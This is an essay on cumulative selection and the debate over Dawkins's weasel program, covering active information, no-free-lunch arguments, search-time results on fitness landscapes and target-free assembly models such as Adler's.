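Arthur's definition has three conditions. The features of a system must vary randomly over time (variation). Some states of the system must last longer than others (differential persistence). The present state must last about as long as recent states did (memory). A change that makes the system less stable is soon followed by another change, while one that makes it more stable tends to last, so the system spends most of its time in long-lasting states.

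The definition does not mention parents, offspring or a population, so Arthur's combination lock can meet all three conditions on its own. If all 23 letters are wrong, the next round of spins has a 59% chance of fixing at least one. With only one letter wrong, the chance is 4%, so a nearly finished phrase lasts much longer than a random one. Random search fails the memory condition because each try is independent of the one before. A stack of progressively finer sieves fails the variation condition because it sorts the gravel without producing any new sizes.

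Standard natural selection is a special case, in which reproduction supplies the memory. Arthur's other examples include Pando, a huge aspen grove that is a single clone. New stems come up within about 40 metres of old ones, and stems last longer in some places than in others, so cumulative selection can produce the grove's shape. He admits ordinary natural selection among the stems could explain this too.

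He also includes artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. They are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes the small change to these numbers that would most reduce the network's errors on a random sample of data. The random sampling provides variation, differential persistence arises because settings that produce large errors change faster than better ones, and the small steps provide memory.

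Arthur raises the objection that these changes are not purely random, since the method steers them toward fewer errors. He thinks including such cases does little harm and compares them to selective breeding, but says he included neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas. The objection seems stronger than he allows. A breeder chooses which animals will mate but does not direct their mutations, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction of improvement before each step. It makes only one new version of the network at a time, so if its changes were blind, the limit of log₂ N bits per generation would be zero. It can improve without choosing among copies because, like the player who knows which letters are right, it uses information about what to change next.

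## The objection that the answer was built in

Critics object that the weasel program contained the finished phrase from the start, much as the guessing game needs someone to tell the player which letters are right. Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland raised this objection in the magazine *Creation Ex Nihilo* in 1998. As TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1* (2003) summarises it, Dawkins meant to show the power of natural selection without intelligence, but choosing the target sentence took intelligence.

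Nobody disputes that the answer was built in. Dawkins himself called the target misleading, and some who raise the objection are not creationists. *How Information Evolves* (Adler, 2026), a paper on how selection could have begun before life, describes the program as in effect "supervised optimization", a search toward an answer that the programmer supplies.

TalkOrigins replies that Dawkins built the program to compare cumulative selection with single-step selection, and that treating it as a model of evolution as a whole misreads his book. This works as a defence of the comparison. Both procedures can use the target phrase, so its presence can't explain the difference in their performance.

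The reply leaves open whether anything in nature rewards partial progress the way the program's score rewards each correct letter. If half-built organs and proteins gave organisms no advantage, Dawkins's comparison would still be correct, but it would tell biologists very little.

### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, turned the objection into a measurement. Let p be the chance that random search finds the target in a given number of tries, and q the chance that some other search finds it in the same number. They define three quantities:

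- endogenous information = −log₂ p, the difficulty of the problem for random search
- exogenous information = −log₂ q, the difficulty that remains for the other search
- active information = log₂(q/p), the difference between the two

Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000, which is 13.6 bits of endogenous information. A correct tip that every digit is even leaves only 3,125 combinations, so eight guesses succeed with probability 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. The tip provides the difference, 5 bits of active information. A false tip can make the search worse than random, in which case the active information is negative.

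For the weasel phrase and 100 tries, the endogenous information is about 126.5 bits. The player in Wilf and Ewens's guessing game finishes within 100 rounds about 52% of the time, so the exogenous information is 0.9 bits. The active information is the difference, about 125.6 bits.

This is much the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's, but he counts the bits as the work of the process that reaches the target, while Dembski and Marks count them as knowledge that the programmer put in. They argue that a program uses outside knowledge when it identifies the fitter offspring, as in the children's game where a seeker hears "warmer" or "colder". They make the same argument about a program that keeps the fitter of two mutated copies and freezes nothing, so their mistake about latching does not invalidate it.

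### No free lunch

The measure is based on the "no free lunch" theorem from machine learning. Under this theorem, all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, provided that none tries the same string twice.

To see why, imagine every possible way of assigning scores to the 27²⁸ strings, and treat all of these landscapes as equally likely. Suppose a program finds a string with a high score. For every landscape in which a particular neighbouring string also scores high, there is another that is identical except that the neighbour scores low. The scores seen so far therefore give no information about the rest, so it makes no difference which untried string the program tests next.

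A method can still do well on one kind of problem, as Dembski and Marks accept, but it must do badly on others. For example, if the weasel program awarded points for wrong letters instead of right ones, keeping the highest-scoring copy would drive the string away from the phrase.

Dembski had applied the theorem to evolution in an earlier book, *No Free Lunch*. According to Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the book argues that evolution can't be more efficient than trying solutions at random. Wilke, a biologist, gives the usual answer that evolution only has to work on biological landscapes, which tend to be smooth enough, and not on all possible landscapes. The theorem therefore fails as an argument against evolution. On a typical landscape drawn from all possible ones, a child with one mutation would be no closer to its parent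 in fitness than a random string would be, whereas in living things it tends to be closer.

It does not dispose of the narrower claim that the weasel program owes its advantage to its scoring rule.

### Changing only the scoring rule

Suppose the program gave one point for the complete phrase and none for anything else. Until the phrase turned up, every copy would score zero, so the score could not guide the choice of parents. Each string the program made would be no more likely to be the phrase than a random one. With the 10,250 strings of Elsberry's run, its chance of producing the phrase would be less than 1 in 10³⁶.

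Crediting whole words falls between crediting single letters and crediting only the full phrase. Suppose the player in the guessing game keeps each word once it is complete and redraws all the others. METHINKS then takes about 2.8 × 10¹¹ tries on average and WEASEL about 390 million, so the total time depends almost entirely on METHINKS.

| What earns credit | Strings needed | Advantage over random search (bits) |
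|---|---|---|
| Each letter, and the player knows which are right | about 104 | 126 |
| Each letter, but only the total is known (Elsberry's run) | 10,250 | 120 |
| Each complete word | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 95 |
| Only the complete phrase | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 0 |

The last column is log₂(27²⁸ / number of strings), a simpler measure related to active information. Even 104 strings is more than a player needs if told which letters are right. Dembski and Marks point out that such a player can identify a phrase of any length in at most 26 tries by guessing A in every position, keeping the ones that are right, then guessing B in the rest, and so on.

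Dembski and Marks are right that the advantage depends on the scoring rule. But the rule gives no advantage without inheritance. If the program redraws every letter of every copy, the same rule yields only a random search. Because the speed depends on both, crediting all 120 bits to the person who wrote the scoring rule is just one way to divide the credit.

### Who supplies the information

Felsenstein, in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, accepts the measure but disputes the conclusion Dembski draws from it. He compares about 10⁴⁰ random tries with about 728 for one version of the program and gets 124 bits. He interprets these bits as describing the shape of the fitness landscape, or how fitness changes between neighbouring genotypes. In his view, natural selection then moves this information from the landscape into the genotype.

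Dembski had presented the paper as support for intelligent design. Felsenstein answers that if a designer had made the landscape smooth, natural selection would still build the organisms. The argument would then favour, at most, a God who works through evolution.

Felsenstein also doubts that smooth fitness landscapes need a designer. When he moves a pebble in his back yard, the trees and fences stay where they are, because most objects interact only weakly with distant ones. He asks whether ordinary physics might be enough to make landscapes smooth, if mutations have similarly limited effects. It is a good question, but the parts of a folded protein are packed much more tightly than the objects in a yard, so it is less obvious that changing one would leave the others unaffected.

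Dembski restated his position in a 2025 monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information". In his summary of it, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he proposes conservation of information as a law of nature in the spirit of the second law of thermodynamics. The law would describe the obstacles to building complex systems and help trace the source of their information.

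Anyone who says that searches "redistribute" information concedes a good deal, because Felsenstein thinks selection moves information from the landscape into the genotype. An ophthalmologist commented under the summary that the law proves natural selection could never have turned a photoreceptor into a camera eye. That doesn't follow, because even if search only moves information around, one would still have to find out how much information the environment can supply.

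### When the landscape gives no guidance

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) calculated how long a population would need to find a new function on a mostly flat fitness landscape. Their strings use the four letters of DNA. A string succeeds if it differs from an ideal sequence in at most a fraction c of its L positions. All other strings are equally fit, so the population drifts at random among them.

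The average time then grows exponentially with L if c is less than 3/4, but no faster than about L² if c is 3/4 or more. A random DNA sequence differs from any given one in about 3/4 of its positions, and mutation without selection moves a population toward that distance, just as it moves weasel strings toward about one correct letter. When c is smaller than 3/4, the population has to drift against this tendency.

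The average bacterial gene is about 1,000 letters long. For a sequence of that length, the paper's supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives about 2,700 steps when c is 3/4 and about 10⁶⁵ when c is 1/2. Life has had at most about 10¹⁴ generations. Even if 10²⁴ independent searches ran for that long, the chance that any of them would succeed is at most 1 in 10²⁶.

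A fitness slope around the target helps only if it extends far enough out. If fitness starts to rise only halfway to the ideal sequence, the population still needs about 10⁶⁵ steps to drift to the foot of the slope. The weasel program would have a similar problem if strings scored nothing until 14 letters were right, because only about one random string in 4.5 trillion has that many.

Selection must also be strong enough to outweigh mutation. Where the slope covers the whole landscape, and each correct letter multiplies fitness by r in a population of N, the time stays manageable if

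c(1 + r^(N−1)/3) ≥ 1.

With a 1% gain per letter and a population of 1,000, this holds for any c above about 1 in 6,900. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, selection would then favour progress all the way to the last letter. The result is mathematically similar to the threshold for the number of copies in the weasel program.

Chatterjee and colleagues also considered many targets scattered at random. For sequences of 1,000 letters, with a slope around each target that extends to sequences differing from it in half their letters, their lower bound on the search time is about 2 × 10⁵⁴ steps divided by the number of targets. It would take about 10⁴⁰ targets to bring that bound within the history of life. That would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of that length, but the calculation does not show whether useful sequences are that common.

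The paper proposes that evolution could still reach the target through a "regeneration process", in which gene duplication or some similar event keeps producing new starting sequences only k mutations away. Most searches move away from the target, but for a sequence of L letters, L(4L)ᵏ restarts are enough to make success almost certain, even without selection. For 1,000 letters and two missing mutations, that is 16 billion restarts.

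Pavlogiannis (2014) notes in the slides *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* that the time also becomes manageable if the sequence consists of many short parts that evolve independently and stay fixed once found. This model is close to that of Wilf and Ewens and to the whole-word version of the weasel, in which the longest word determines how long the search takes.

### What is known about real landscapes

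*Tinkering evolution* (2014), a summary from IST Austria, where two of the paper's authors worked, went further than the paper. It stated that any meaningful innovation would take unrealistically long if a sequence simply explored the landscape. Wilke objected to the paper itself, accepting its mathematics but arguing that the exponential times came from assuming flat valleys around the peaks. He pointed out that the time is logarithmic on a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak. In his view, the paper amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed.

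That is a little harsh, since knowing how far a slope has to reach is useful. But Wilke is right that mathematics alone can't settle which kind of landscape organisms live on. He cites experiments on a key innovation in the bacterium *E. coli* and computer simulations in which complex functions evolved. He also cites an estimate by Knowles and McLysaght that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

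These cases show that evolution does find new functions, so flat valleys can't describe every case. But they don't show how typical such routes are. Function may be common among short molecules. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an experiment in which Bartel and Szostak isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a reaction, from a large pool of random sequences, but doubt that this could work in general for long sequences.

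Many landscapes are neither flat nor perfectly smooth, because the effect of one mutation depends on others. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) proves that on some of these, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. Even on some single-peaked landscapes where a short path is available from everywhere, a population guided by selection takes a very long path on average. The weasel landscape has neither problem because each letter counts independently of the other 27. But Wilke and his co-authors found in simulations that some kinds of interaction between mutations speed evolution up.

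Wilke regards the relation between genes and traits as the main open problem in evolutionary biology, in particular how similar the sequences of different well-adapted forms are. That similarity matters greatly for the objection to the weasel program, but nobody has measured it in general.

### Models without a target phrase

Another response to the objection is to build models that don't specify the finished answer in advance. In *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996), Dawkins describes programs that breed simulated spider webs. Genes control how each web is built, simulated flies hit it at random, and the program scores the web by weighing the flies caught against the silk used.

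The programmers still decide which features of a web the genes can alter and how much silk a fly is worth. They also have to supply a score, but it corresponds to something in the life of a real spider, which must eat and make silk. The webs therefore model natural selection better than either the weasel program or the biomorphs.

Adler goes further and removes the explicit score. In "stability-driven assembly", the building blocks A, B and C join at random into longer strings. Each string lasts for a fixed number of generations and then disappears, while new blocks keep arriving. Long-lasting strings accumulate, so they take part in more later joinings. Adler argues that this amounts to selection without copying, a target or a fitness function, and contrasts it with the weasel program on these grounds.

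In simulations where every string lasted one generation, no string became dominant. When some lasted longer, the variety of the population fell from about 6 bits to about 4, roughly like going from 64 equally common strings to 16. In a version that recombined pieces of strings, variety fell to about 3 bits.

However, Adler set the lifetimes by hand. ABCABA lasts 100 generations, ABC and ABA last 50, AB and BC last 30, and every other string lasts one. These lifetimes act as a scoring rule that even rewards partial progress, because AB can grow into ABC or ABA, and those two join to make ABCABA. The programmer therefore chose the favoured string almost as much as Dawkins chose his phrase.

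The chemical version is less open to this complaint. It starts from simple fragments such as methane and benzene, and after 1,000 generations one molecule that Adler had not specified made up about 54% of the population. But Adler's formula sets how long each molecule lasts, from 1 to 40 generations. For example, it adds 0.8 of a generation for each atom other than hydrogen and subtracts 0.3 for each rotatable bond, up to ten. Adler calls the formula a heuristic and proposes basing future versions on thermodynamics and reaction rates. Adler also proposes experiments in reactors, where chemists could measure how long each compound lasts.
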